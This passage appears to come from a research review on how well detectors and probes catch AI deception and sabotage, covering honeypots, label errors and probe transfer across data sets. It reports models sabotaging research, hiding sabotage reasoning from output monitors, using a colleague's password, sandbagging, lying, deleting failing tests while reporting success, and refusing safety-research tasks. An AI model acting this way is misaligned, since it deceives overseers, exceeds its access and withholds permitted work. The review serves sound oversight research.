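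Testers can reduce the subject's awareness of being tested by starting from real work. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took the opening of a real coding session from a public collection and had a language model simulate what came next. Unlike in the replays described earlier, the simulated user and tools steered the agent towards an opportunity to misbehave. In one scenario, the agent's password failed and a colleague's working password was in a nearby file.

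A judge model compared each transcript with real ones and chose the more realistic. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time, but chose simulations built from scratch with Gram's prompt only 29% of the time. However, the judge also read the real opening of each continued session, so some of the resemblance came from that opening. The 90 continuations in this comparison also came from only ten original sessions. Across all 900 continuations, the agent showed signs of being unsure whether it was in a test in five, and never said outright that it was. One in 100 of the real sessions showed similar signs.

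### Too few positives to measure recall

The better a model behaves, the less its honeypot runs reveal about a detector. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, so a detector's recall could not be calculated on their data. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview that were designed to be more realistic. They found no egregious scheming and one case in which the model considered sabotage unprompted. Even if the audits missed nothing, finding no egregious scheming in 160 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%, at 95% confidence.

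Running more tests helps only if the behaviour is fairly common. The table shows how many runs a tester would need, on average, to get 60 positives. If the detector caught all 60, the tester could put an upper bound of 4.9% on its miss rate.

| Rate of misbehaviour | Runs needed for 60 positives |
|---|---|
| 8% | 750 |
| 2.5% | 2,400 |
| 0.2% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 600,000 |

As with planted cases, the 60 would also have to be reasonably independent. Petri can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, so one run may contain several branches with the same beginning. Counting each branch as a separate positive would make the result look more precise than it is.

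Some kinds of misbehaviour are much harder to produce than others. Lim and Neo studied overeagerness, in which an agent exceeds its authority while trying to do what the user wants. The agent used a colleague's password in 1 to 6 of every 100 runs, depending on the model. Even if a detector caught all six cases from the worst model, its miss rate on similar cases could still be as high as 39%.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the behaviours behind an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its researchers divided the incident into four steps and had an auditing model try to elicit each one from a model called GLM 5.2. The auditing model elicited all four, but some steps took many more trials than others. A tester who collected positives this way would get mostly examples of the easy steps unless they deliberately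 balanced the collection.

Another way to get more positives is to start the model partway through a bad act. In its larger study, UK AISI gave models a history in which earlier actions had begun to sabotage the research, then checked whether they continued. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. The model under test chose only the continuation. A detector that flags the whole transcript may have caught only the beginning, which another model wrote, so the tester should score the continuation separately.

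The cases also differed in how well the model hid what it was doing. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued it, its reasoning and output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A monitor that sees only output might do well on continuations from those two models and badly on ones from Mythos Preview, so pooling the models' results could hide the failure.

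### Harmless runs are not ordinary use

Security decoys have no production purpose, as *Optional Traps* (2026) notes, so they supply almost no harmless sessions. If all 1,000 sessions on a decoy are attacks, a detector that flags every session has perfect recall and precision, but its false positive rate on a company's real server would be 100%.

Honeypots for AI models produce negatives, because the model often does the task without taking the opportunity to misbehave. These runs help find certain kinds of false alarm. Souly and colleagues used a grader model that flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. People reviewed some of the flagged runs and judged all of those to be false alarms, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification for doing a less than optimal job. A detector that makes this mistake would probably also make it in real research.

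A detector's false positive rate on honeypot runs could be higher or lower than its rate in deployment, because every honeypot run contains a temptation and most of agents' ordinary work does not. A detector that reacts to discussion of AI oversight might wrongly flag many honeypot runs but almost no ordinary programming. Another might wrongly flag few honeypot runs but many everyday runs with broken tools or confused instructions.

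Refusals can also distort the measured false positive rate. In tests by Souly and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often refused to help with safety research. A refusal counts as a negative, and usually an easy one, because it leaves no suspicious work to examine. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4% of completed harmless tasks and no refusals. If half of the negatives are refusals, its measured false positive rate is 2%. UK AISI's later study found almost no refusals by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, so the same detector could appear to get worse only because the models refused less.

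Google DeepMind used real codebases, which makes the harmless runs more like deployments of agents that work on AI safety code, but not more like internal traffic in general.

### Subjects who leave the bait alone

Suppose a detector catches careless attackers more often than careful ones, and that careless attackers are much more likely to take the bait.

| Type of attacker | Share of honeypot catches | Share of real attackers | Detector's recall |
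|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 90% | 40% | 95% |
| Careful | 10% | 60% | 50% |

The detector's recall on the honeypot data is

0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%,

but its recall on real attackers is

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 50% = 68%.

The detector's miss rate for each type of attacker is the same in both places, but its overall miss rate rises from 9.5% to 32% because the mix of attackers differs. For the mix to change this much, a careless attacker has to be 13.5 times as likely as a careful one to end up among the catches.

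The ranking of detectors can change too. A second detector that caught 85% of careless attackers and 75% of careful ones would score 84% on the honeypot data, so a developer would choose the first. On real attackers, the second would score 79%, which is 11 percentage points higher than the first.

A tester who knew the real mix of careful and careless attackers could correct for the difference by reweighting the honeypot results, but the estimate would still depend on the few careful attackers in the data. Only 20 of 200 attackers caught by the honeypot would be careful, and a detector that detected 10 of those 20 could have a true recall on careful attackers of about 27% to 73%. Its recall on all real attackers would then be between about 54% and 82%, even if its recall on careless ones were known exactly. The real mix is usually unknown too, because careful attackers are the hardest to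 count.

Reweighting also assumes that the careful attackers who took the bait resemble those who didn't. Those who took it may well be the least careful of the group. Nobody can check this from the honeypot data, since the others left no record of an attack.

The same problem arises with a single AI model, except that the selection is between occasions rather than attackers. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident that it won't be caught. Its honeypot runs would then contain no sabotage, or only impulsive acts committed when it was less cautious. A detector could catch all of those acts and still miss the sabotage that the model delayed until it seemed safe.

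A tester can look for signs of this by using baits that vary in how tempting they are. If a detector catches 95% of the subjects who take an obvious opportunity but only 70% of those who take a subtle one, its recall on subjects who ignore both is probably lower still. If recall is about the same for every bait, the tester has some reason to think that selection matters less, although the most cautious subjects will still be missing from the data.

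## Whether the labelled cases are the behaviour of interest

Even a subject that responds to a honeypot may not have done what the label describes. An agent that copies a customer file to an outside address may be stealing it, or it may have misread its instructions. Before comparing a detector's results on two kinds of data, a developer needs to check that "positive" means the same thing in both, because changing the label alone can change recall.

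### The same alerts under two labels

Suppose an agent sent a customer file outside the company in each of 100 transcripts, and in 60 of them it also deliberately hid this from its user. A detector flags 57 of those 60 and 13 of the other 40. The same alerts give a recall of 70% if a positive is any transcript in which the file was sent, but 95% (57 out of 60) if a positive is a transcript in which the agent deceived its user.

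A tester can check the label "sent the file" against the network logs, much as a program confirmed each act of sabotage in Storf and colleagues' sandboxes. The label "deceived its user" is harder to check because it also depends on why the agent left the transfer out of its report, and logs don't record the agent's reasons.

A model can also behave harmfully without any deceptive intent. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested probes that measure whether a model believes it is being honest. They caught 96% to 100% of the bad behaviour of a model called the Liar, but missed a second model, the Fanatic, which did not regard its harmful behaviour as deceptive. Missing the Fanatic is a detection failure if the label is "harmful", but not if the label is "knowingly deceptive", because the Fanatic is then not a positive case.

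The same label can cover different behaviours even within one benchmark. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three settings from Liars' Bench, a collection of language models' lies. In the first, the model denies knowing an answer; in the second, it chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions; and in the third, it contradicts its established description of itself. A detector's average score across the three would not show which of these lies it can recognise.

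Many papers don't clearly define what they are testing for. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, a review of 445 AI evaluations found that papers "frequently fail to define concepts". *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming for lacking a strong theoretical framework.

### Does anyone have a confirmed case of strategic deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers cannot yet test detectors of strategic deception properly. By strategic deception they mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Their argument has four steps:

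1. To show that a detector catches strategic deception, a tester needs cases that they can confidently label as strategic deception, and others that they can confidently label as honest.
2. Such a label is a claim about what the model believed and wanted, as well as about what it wrote.
3. The existing cases might instead be conditioned responses, role-play, or statements that the model believed in that context.
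4. A high score on those cases therefore does not establish that the detector would catch strategic deception.

The conclusion is about missing evidence. An existing detector might work well on strategic deception, but nobody could currently show that it does.

A dog that only wants to play outside may whine at the door as a conditioned response, because whining has worked before, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. One way to tell habit from strategy is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, it is probably acting from habit.

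The same doubt applies to "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Anthropic found that simple probes could catch them, because the models' activations showed clearly whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. But the models may only have been responding to a cue, not trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic left open whether similar probes would work on deception that arose naturally.

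Some responses labelled as dishonest may be role-play. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, makes the model a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After an incident that nobody else knows about, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, which MASK would label as dishonest. But it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named AI safety researchers. Gemini may therefore have been writing a character's lie, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking who wrote a prompt may itself draw attention to how artificial the prompt is.

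**Altered beliefs.** Smith and colleagues also told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another developer's model. Gemini usually kept the new identity when told to stop role-playing, and gave it up only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts. When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", telling it to stop was enough to make it drop the identity. Smith and colleagues treat a belief as whatever best predicts behaviour, and on that view the instruction without "pretend" seems to have changed what Gemini believed. If so, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, though a tester who knew that the model normally calls itself Gemini might label it a lie.

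### Five proposed remedies

Testers could label statements that a model believes to be false and ignore its intent. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) defines lies this way. Such cases are easier to produce than strategic deception, and the tester doesn't have to establish a motive. But Smith and colleagues point out that the tester still has to establish what the model believes. A model trained to give a wrong answer on cue may not believe that the answer is wrong, and it is unclear whether a line spoken in character counts as a falsehood.

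In one test, *Telling FIBS* kept a multiple-choice question only if the model gave the same answer in all ten neutral runs. It then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer, and labelled the changed answers deceptive. The ten runs make it unlikely that the original answer was a guess, but on their own they can't show that the hint left the model's belief unchanged.

Another remedy is to take labels from a model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues accept this method for current models. However, it labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its plan. A test built this way can't distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of written plans to deceive, and future models may be able to deceive without writing a plan.

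Researchers can also train a model to deceive, producing what they call a model organism. Smith and colleagues object that training can change what a model does without giving it the intended belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said.

Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 model organisms of their own. Some treated the user as female, for example, but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers discarded any run in which the model's reasoning didn't clearly show the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained gender in 78% of these cases, and those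 built on Qwen 3.5 27B in 60%.

Three detectors did much worse on these models than on the same base models under prompts that encouraged lying. The scores below are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives the detector does not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads activations during the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
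| Probe that reads activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier that uses the model's answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The drop has more than one cause. When Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model the gender secret in its prompt, the first probe and the classifier were already near chance, so they fail on this style of lying even without training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that training caused its decline.

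A language model that read the model organisms' reasoning did best, at 0.82. But the researchers had selected for reasoning that revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. More generally, proving that a model is lying already requires some way to detect the lie, so test sets built from proven lies will leave out the lies that nobody can yet detect.

Cases from real use could provide better evidence of a model's beliefs, especially when an agent acts. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests passed, its actions contradict its report. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about such research, but warn that real cases have more possible explanations than staged ones. Many may be habits learned in training, and current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary use.

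The last remedy is to train a detector on simple lies and hope it also catches strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether it does without confirmed strategic cases, and that a company would want such a check before pausing a deployment because of an alert. They don't predict that the remedy will fail.

### Acts that matter whatever the motive

The best reply to this argument is that many detectors don't need to determine the agent's intent. If a company wants to stop agents from sending customer files outside the company, it can label each transcript by whether a file left. A detector that catches 95% of these transfers is useful whether the agent was scheming, playing a role or confused. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of models sabotaging code, and a reviewer can confirm such damage without knowing why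 the model caused it.

Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among many, and can help even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Under the strong hope, it supports claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has goal G". They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods. Smith and colleagues also accept that specific behaviours in current models would be a useful target and harder to fake.

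The reply works for a monitor that blocks or investigates particular acts, but less well for predicting what a model will do next. An agent that deleted a log by mistake may never do so again, but one that deleted it to protect a hidden goal is likely to commit more sabotage. A model that is waiting for a safe opportunity to misbehave has not yet done anything that a tester could check.

### Two detectors that misled in opposite directions

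Labels for acts can be wrong too. In 2026, a team testing models for scheming discovered by reading transcripts that its automatic detectors had misled it in two opposite ways.

One detector of covert actions was used on a scenario in which an agent learned that a harmful successor was about to be deployed alongside it. The detector flagged 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's 60 runs, so the model seemed largely indifferent to the harm. The team then built a classifier to detect any response, open or covert. It detected a response in every run, and in 88% of runs Opus had responded openly, for example by objecting in its report. The detector had counted covert acts correctly, but the team had mistaken a lack of covert action for a lack of any response. The team nearly dropped another model, MiniMax-M3, from the study for the same reason.

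The opposite error made OpenAI's o1 appear to be scheming. The team's measure was positive if a model misbehaved more when it believed nobody was watching, and o1 scored +0.40, the strongest result in the project. Some scenarios began with an empty output file, and the scoring program counted the missing entries as a covert violation on the model's first turn, when the model had only read files. A single violation was enough to flag the whole run. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 (95%) were false alarms, and o1's score fell to zero after the correction.

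The classifier that exposed the first error also needs checking. Its labels matched a person's on all 35 transcripts the team had set aside, but at 95% confidence the two could still differ on up to 8.2% of similar transcripts. Because only one person labelled the transcripts, this comparison would not reveal any mistakes that the person and the classifier shared.

### How label errors change the measured recall

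Suppose that 25% of the cases labelled positive are not really positives. A detector flags 95% of true positives and 5% of negatives, including the mislabelled ones. Its apparent recall is

0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% = 72.5%.

In general, if e is the share of labelled positives that are wrong, r is the true recall and q is the share of the mislabelled cases that the detector flags,

apparent recall = (1 − e) × r + e × q.

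Even a perfect detector would score only 75% here, because the cases counted as misses would all be ones it had classified correctly. A developer who adjusted it to flag those cases would make it worse.

Mislabelled positives usually resemble real ones, which is often why someone mislabelled them. The detector may then flag far more than 5% of them:

| Share of mislabelled positives that the detector flags | Apparent recall |
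|---|---|
| 5% | 72.5% |
| 50% | 83.8% |
| 95% | 95.0% |

The detector's true recall is 95% in every row, but its apparent recall rises as it gets worse at distinguishing mislabelled cases from real ones.

An error rate of 25% is plausible. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 recheck the labels, and about a quarter changed. Cooney and colleagues examined a setting in Liars' Bench that labels a model as lying if it answers correctly in neutral conditions but wrongly under pressure. Their checking model disputed the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. A dispute doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because the checking model makes mistakes and the tested model may have contradicted its own belief even if that belief was false.

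Errors among the negatives can matter even more. Suppose a detector has a true false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%, but 1% of the labelled negatives are really positives. Its apparent false positive rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 95% ≈ 1.05%,

about ten times the true rate. Most of the apparent false alarms would be correct detections.

Smith and colleagues found possible errors of this kind in MASK. In one example, a church assistant admits that the staff know about rodents in the building, but invents several reassuring details, including a pest control company. MASK labels the reply honest because it checks only whether the assistant lied about what the staff knew. If a detector flagged the invented details, that would count as a false alarm.

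### How a surface cue can beat a better detector

Suppose every labelled positive in a test set contains a denial of knowledge, because the testers used a scenario that provokes denials. A quarter of these positives are mislabelled, as before. Detector A recognises deception, and detector B flags every denial. Suppose also that denials are much less closely associated with deception in deployment than in the test.

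| | Detector A (deception) | Detector B (denials) |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent recall on the test set | 72.5% | 100% |
| False positive rate on the test set | 5% | 2% |
| Recall in deployment | 95% | 20% |
| False positive rate in deployment | 5% | 10% |

A developer would choose B, even though it is much worse in deployment. Correcting the labels would not change the choice. A's recall on the test set would rise to 95%, but B's would still be 100% because all the true positives also contain a denial.

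*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) found a cue almost this strong in real test data. In one setting of Liars' Bench, 125 of a Llama model's 139 lies denied knowing an answer. Ranking replies only by whether they contained such a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. A probe with a similar score on this setting might have learned only to detect these denials.

Instructions can act as cues as well. The probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) learned from factual statements that followed an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The study concludes that its probes detect intent, but the training label records only which instruction the model received. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how often such a label matches actual lying in a game where obeying the deceptive instruction means answering falsely. If half of the instructions are deceptive, and the model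 lies in a share h of cases under the honest instruction and a share d under the deceptive one,

agreement = ½ × [(1 − h) + d].

With h = 2% and d = 62%, the instruction matches the behaviour in 80% of cases. With h = 0 and d = 100%, it always matches, so one cannot tell from the data whether a probe detects the lie or the instruction. In the study, probes trained on such instructions did not rank actual lying consistently when tested on the model's own answers.

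Testers can check whether a detector relies on a cue by separating the cue from the behaviour. *Position* (2026) ran existing deception probes on harmless falsehoods, such as sarcasm, deliberately wrong answers in a game and lines the model was asked to recite. The probes often raised false alarms. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) built data sets in which truth and a possible cue pointed in opposite directions. Many of the eight probes it tested strongly tracked cues such as whether the model had followed its instructions or how likely its response was.

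The equivalent check for detector B is to add honest denials to the negatives. B would flag all of them, while A would flag about 5%. The positives and negatives also need to match in their other features. *The Geometry of Lies* compared lies with honest denials, but they answered different questions, so a detector could still have separated them by topic.

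## How much performance varies between data sets of the same kind

A detector that relies on a surface cue can fail on a new data set that lacks the cue, even if testers built both sets in the same way. This makes it harder to compare kinds of data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the bad cases in a synthetic set and 70% in a honeypot set. The drop is evidence that honeypot cases are harder to detect only if detection rates on two synthetic sets usually differ by much less than 20 percentage points. Published tests suggest that they often differ by more.

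### Apollo Research's probes and the choice of negatives

Some of the best published results for deception probes come from Apollo Research. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

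The two results use different negatives. The AUROCs compare deceptive responses with honest ones from the test data, but the 1% false positive rate comes from chat unrelated to deception. The probe could raise many more false alarms on honest replies about insider trading than on that chat. If honest and deceptive scores both followed bell curves of the same width, then at an AUROC of 0.96, a threshold that caught 95% of the deceptive responses would also flag about 20% of the honest ones. Reducing those false alarms to 1% would cut recall to about 56%, whereas at an AUROC of 0.999 recall would still be about 98%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of negatives can matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that the probe sometimes responds to the topic of deception rather than to deceptive intent, and they consider its performance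 insufficient for a robust defence.

*The Geometry of Lies* reports a more extreme case from the Liars' Bench setting in which a Llama model falsely denies knowing answers. One detector caught 88% of these lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. Its false positive rate depended on which honest replies counted as negatives.

| Negatives | Share that the detector flagged |
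|---|---|
| Replies to ordinary instructions | 1% |
| All honest answers in the same setting | about 6% |
| Honest denials of knowledge in the same setting | 95% |

A threshold set on ordinary replies can also be too strict. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.936 in this setting but flagged none of the 139 lies at such a threshold.

Even the AUROC of 0.936 is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers also ranked the answers along 1,000 random directions in the model's activations, and the best 2.5% of those directions scored about 0.926 or higher. Random directions could have done so well because most of these lies are denials of knowledge, the cue described earlier.

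### Deception probes on unfamiliar data sets

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested a probe based on Apollo's instructions on ten deception data sets, using Gemma 2 9B, a much smaller model than Apollo's. The average AUROC was 0.689, and individual scores ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. Probes trained on part of each data set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets, so the activations usually contained enough information to separate honest and deceptive responses, but the instruction-trained probe was not using the right information.

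The smaller model is probably not the only reason for the low scores. In *The Geometry of Lies*, probes on Apollo's 70-billion-parameter model averaged 0.983 on the data set they were trained on and 0.732 on five others. Six of the 30 transfers scored below chance.

An independent researcher reported even worse transfer on an online forum in 2026, after testing five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on three of Apollo's data sets. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 when the training and test examples came from the same set, but only 0.468 across 30 transfers between sets. Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) scored between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

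The study's 30 results come from only six pairs of training and test sets, each repeated on five models, and the role-play set contains just 84 honest dialogues. The small models read responses that the 70-billion-parameter model had written. The role-play responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so the probes may have learned features of the format. The study does not show that Apollo's original probes fail.

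The size of the drop also depends on how researchers build the probe. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on Apollo's role-play data and tested it on sandbagging. Its AUROC was 0.606 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 for the same model in the forum study. They read activations from near the middle of the model, while the forum study read them about a quarter of the way through. Other details differed too, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap.

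Transfer can also look perfect when the two data sets are too similar. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on lies about one topic and tested them on lies about others, and all six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every topic used the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used more varied material and found mixed results. Probes trained on any of five types of truth transferred well to the other four, but a probe trained on another kind of lying scored only about 0.28 on those five types.

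### When models produce the lies themselves

Scripted training data could explain some of these failures, because a probe may learn to recognise an instruction to lie, or the unnatural text of a pre-written lie, instead of deception itself. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that in one data set, 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive may contain no deception, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie.

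Hopkins and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, tested this explanation by training detectors on lies that the models produced themselves. They asked a model a question in neutral conditions, asked it again under pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. GPT-5, given the correct answers, then reviewed the cases and changed about a quarter of the labels. The final data set had about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight families of models.

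In one setting, the model must solve a chess problem after learning that it will be shut down if its rating gets too high. In another, a star marks the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model picks that answer and justifies it without mentioning the star. In many of the settings, nobody told the model to lie, so they are closer to honeypot data than to synthetic data by the definitions used here.

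The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using about 5,000 examples in each training run. They trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking a model that had not been fine-tuned. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples, and longer training did not close the gap between the two groups.

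Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie. A detector trained on cases where a model falsely denied being able to work with ASCII text also worked well on cases where a model deliberately played bad chess moves. In both, the model pretends to be less able than it is. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy, where a model abandons its own view to agree with the user, worked reasonably well on other forms. But detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, and detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught sandbagging.

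Large models often did better without any training. When the researchers asked Qwen3-235B whether a transcript contained a lie, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma 3 27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Models of all sizes did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves. The high scores may partly reflect the labelling method, because another language model labelled which responses were lies.

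These models produced their own lies, so scripted data can't be the only reason detectors fail to transfer. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to report why it gave an answer. For example, the star might influence its choice without affecting its explanation, in which case the model would not know the explanation was false. Their other suggestions follow Smith and colleagues' objections to deception labels.

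Label errors may also contribute. GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels in one sycophancy setting. If the remaining errors in a setting follow a pattern, a detector can learn that pattern and score better on more data from that setting, but not elsewhere. The result applies only to one family of models and one light form of fine-tuning, so other methods might transfer better.

### Holding out one data set at a time

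In ordinary cross-validation, researchers mix all their data sets and test on examples left out of training, so the detector has been trained on other examples from every source. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, they exclude an entire data set from training, test on it, and repeat this for each data set.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compared cross-validation with holding out one data set at a time, using 18 data sets with about 105,000 harmless and malicious prompts. The malicious ones included jailbreaks, requests for harmful information and prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin merged two very similar sets, leaving 17 to hold out. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on the held-out data sets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

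A detector can do well under cross-validation by recognising where a prompt came from. Eleven of the 17 data sets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so knowing that a prompt came from one of them was enough to classify it. A separate classifier identified the source of a prompt with 96.6% accuracy. But this cannot fully explain the gap, which was still 12.5 percentage points on five data sets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts.

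Six of the held-out sets contained only malicious prompts, so accuracy on each is the same as recall.

| Held-out data set | Recall |
|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | 79.4% |
| LLMail | 71.4% |
| yanismiraoui | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% |

Recall differs by an average of 26 percentage points between pairs of these six sets, and by at least 20 points in 8 of the 15 pairs. If a developer tested a detector like this on one synthetic set and one honeypot set, a 20-point drop on the honeypot set would be weak evidence that honeypot cases were harder. Some of the variation comes from differences between types of attack, but recall differs by 48 points between AdvBench and HarmBench, which are both collections of harmful requests.

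False positive rates also varied. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly, a collection of general questions and instructions, but 17.4% of emails from the energy company Enron. If a developer tested on only one of these sets, the detector could look either very precise or unusable, depending on the set.

Results on one model were also a poor guide to results on another. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

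### Methods that improve transfer

More varied training data can help probes work on new data sets. In *The Geometry of Lies*, probes trained on a single data set had an average AUROC of 0.732 on the others. Training on five data sets together and testing on the remaining one raised the average to 0.850. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a probe trained on every domain did well on all of them, but this does not show how the probe would perform on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

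*Telling FIBS* used far more data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, most of them artificial conversations in which a model answers a question about its earlier honesty. Training on more of these transcripts made the probes better at detecting sabotage in SHADE-Arena, where the best one reached an AUROC of 0.987. Every training size included all 28 families, so the experiment shows that more data helped but not whether more variety would also help.

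The same study tested a probe on two models that denied having a particular hidden goal, one lying and the other telling the truth. The probe separated their denials with an AUROC of 0.995. With a threshold chosen on its usual kind of data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had found that probes performed close to chance on models trained to lie. The new probes had much more training data and could combine information from several layers and many words, so the study does not establish which change mattered most.

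These results conflict with those of Hopkins and colleagues, who found that combining data sets did not improve transfer. The two teams used different detectors and different definitions of a lie. The *Telling FIBS* training data consist mainly of false statements that the transcript contradicts, which are much easier to label than lies about a model's private beliefs. *Telling FIBS* also used a more specific question for the longer transcripts in another sabotage benchmark, after a general one caused false alarms. A developer facing an unknown kind of sabotage might not know which question to use.

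Other methods try to make better use of existing training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* varied the instructions used in training, and Yoo and Skapars restricted which parts of the activations a probe could use. *The Geometry of Lies* asked a model to play honest and deceptive characters and took the difference between its average activations in the two groups.

| Method | AUROC without it | AUROC with it |
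|---|---|---|
| Choosing one instruction pair for ten data sets | 0.689 | 0.721 |
| Choosing the best instruction pair for each data set | 0.689 | 0.797 |
| Selecting parts of the activations, tested on insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 |
| Selecting parts of the activations, tested on sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Comparing honest and deceptive characters, with Llama | 0.732 | 0.916 |

The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, far more than the choice of factual statements or layer. Instructions about lying under pressure, for example, worked best on a data set in which the model had a reason to protect an organisation. But the average of 0.797 relies on hindsight, because the researchers used each data set's labels to find its best probe. When they created new data for 16 known types of deception, the probe designed for a type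 beat the standard one in 12 cases but was among the three best in only 8. Targeting a probe therefore helps if the developer knows which type of deception to expect.

The ranking of these probes was unstable even within a single data set. The researchers randomly split each of the ten sets in half and compared 16 probes on each half. The probe that came first on one half also came first on the other only 45% of the time. A change in the top-ranked detector is therefore weak evidence that two kinds of data differ, especially if the leading detectors have similar scores.

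Yoo and Skapars used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most across the role-play training examples. They first used labelled test data to search for the components that transferred best. A probe restricted to about 8 to 15 of these nearly matched one trained directly on the test data, so the role-play examples contained useful information about other kinds of deception. They then had a language model, which did not see the test data, read examples for each component and judge whether it represented something general. Selecting components this way achieved 78% of the possible improvement on insider trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

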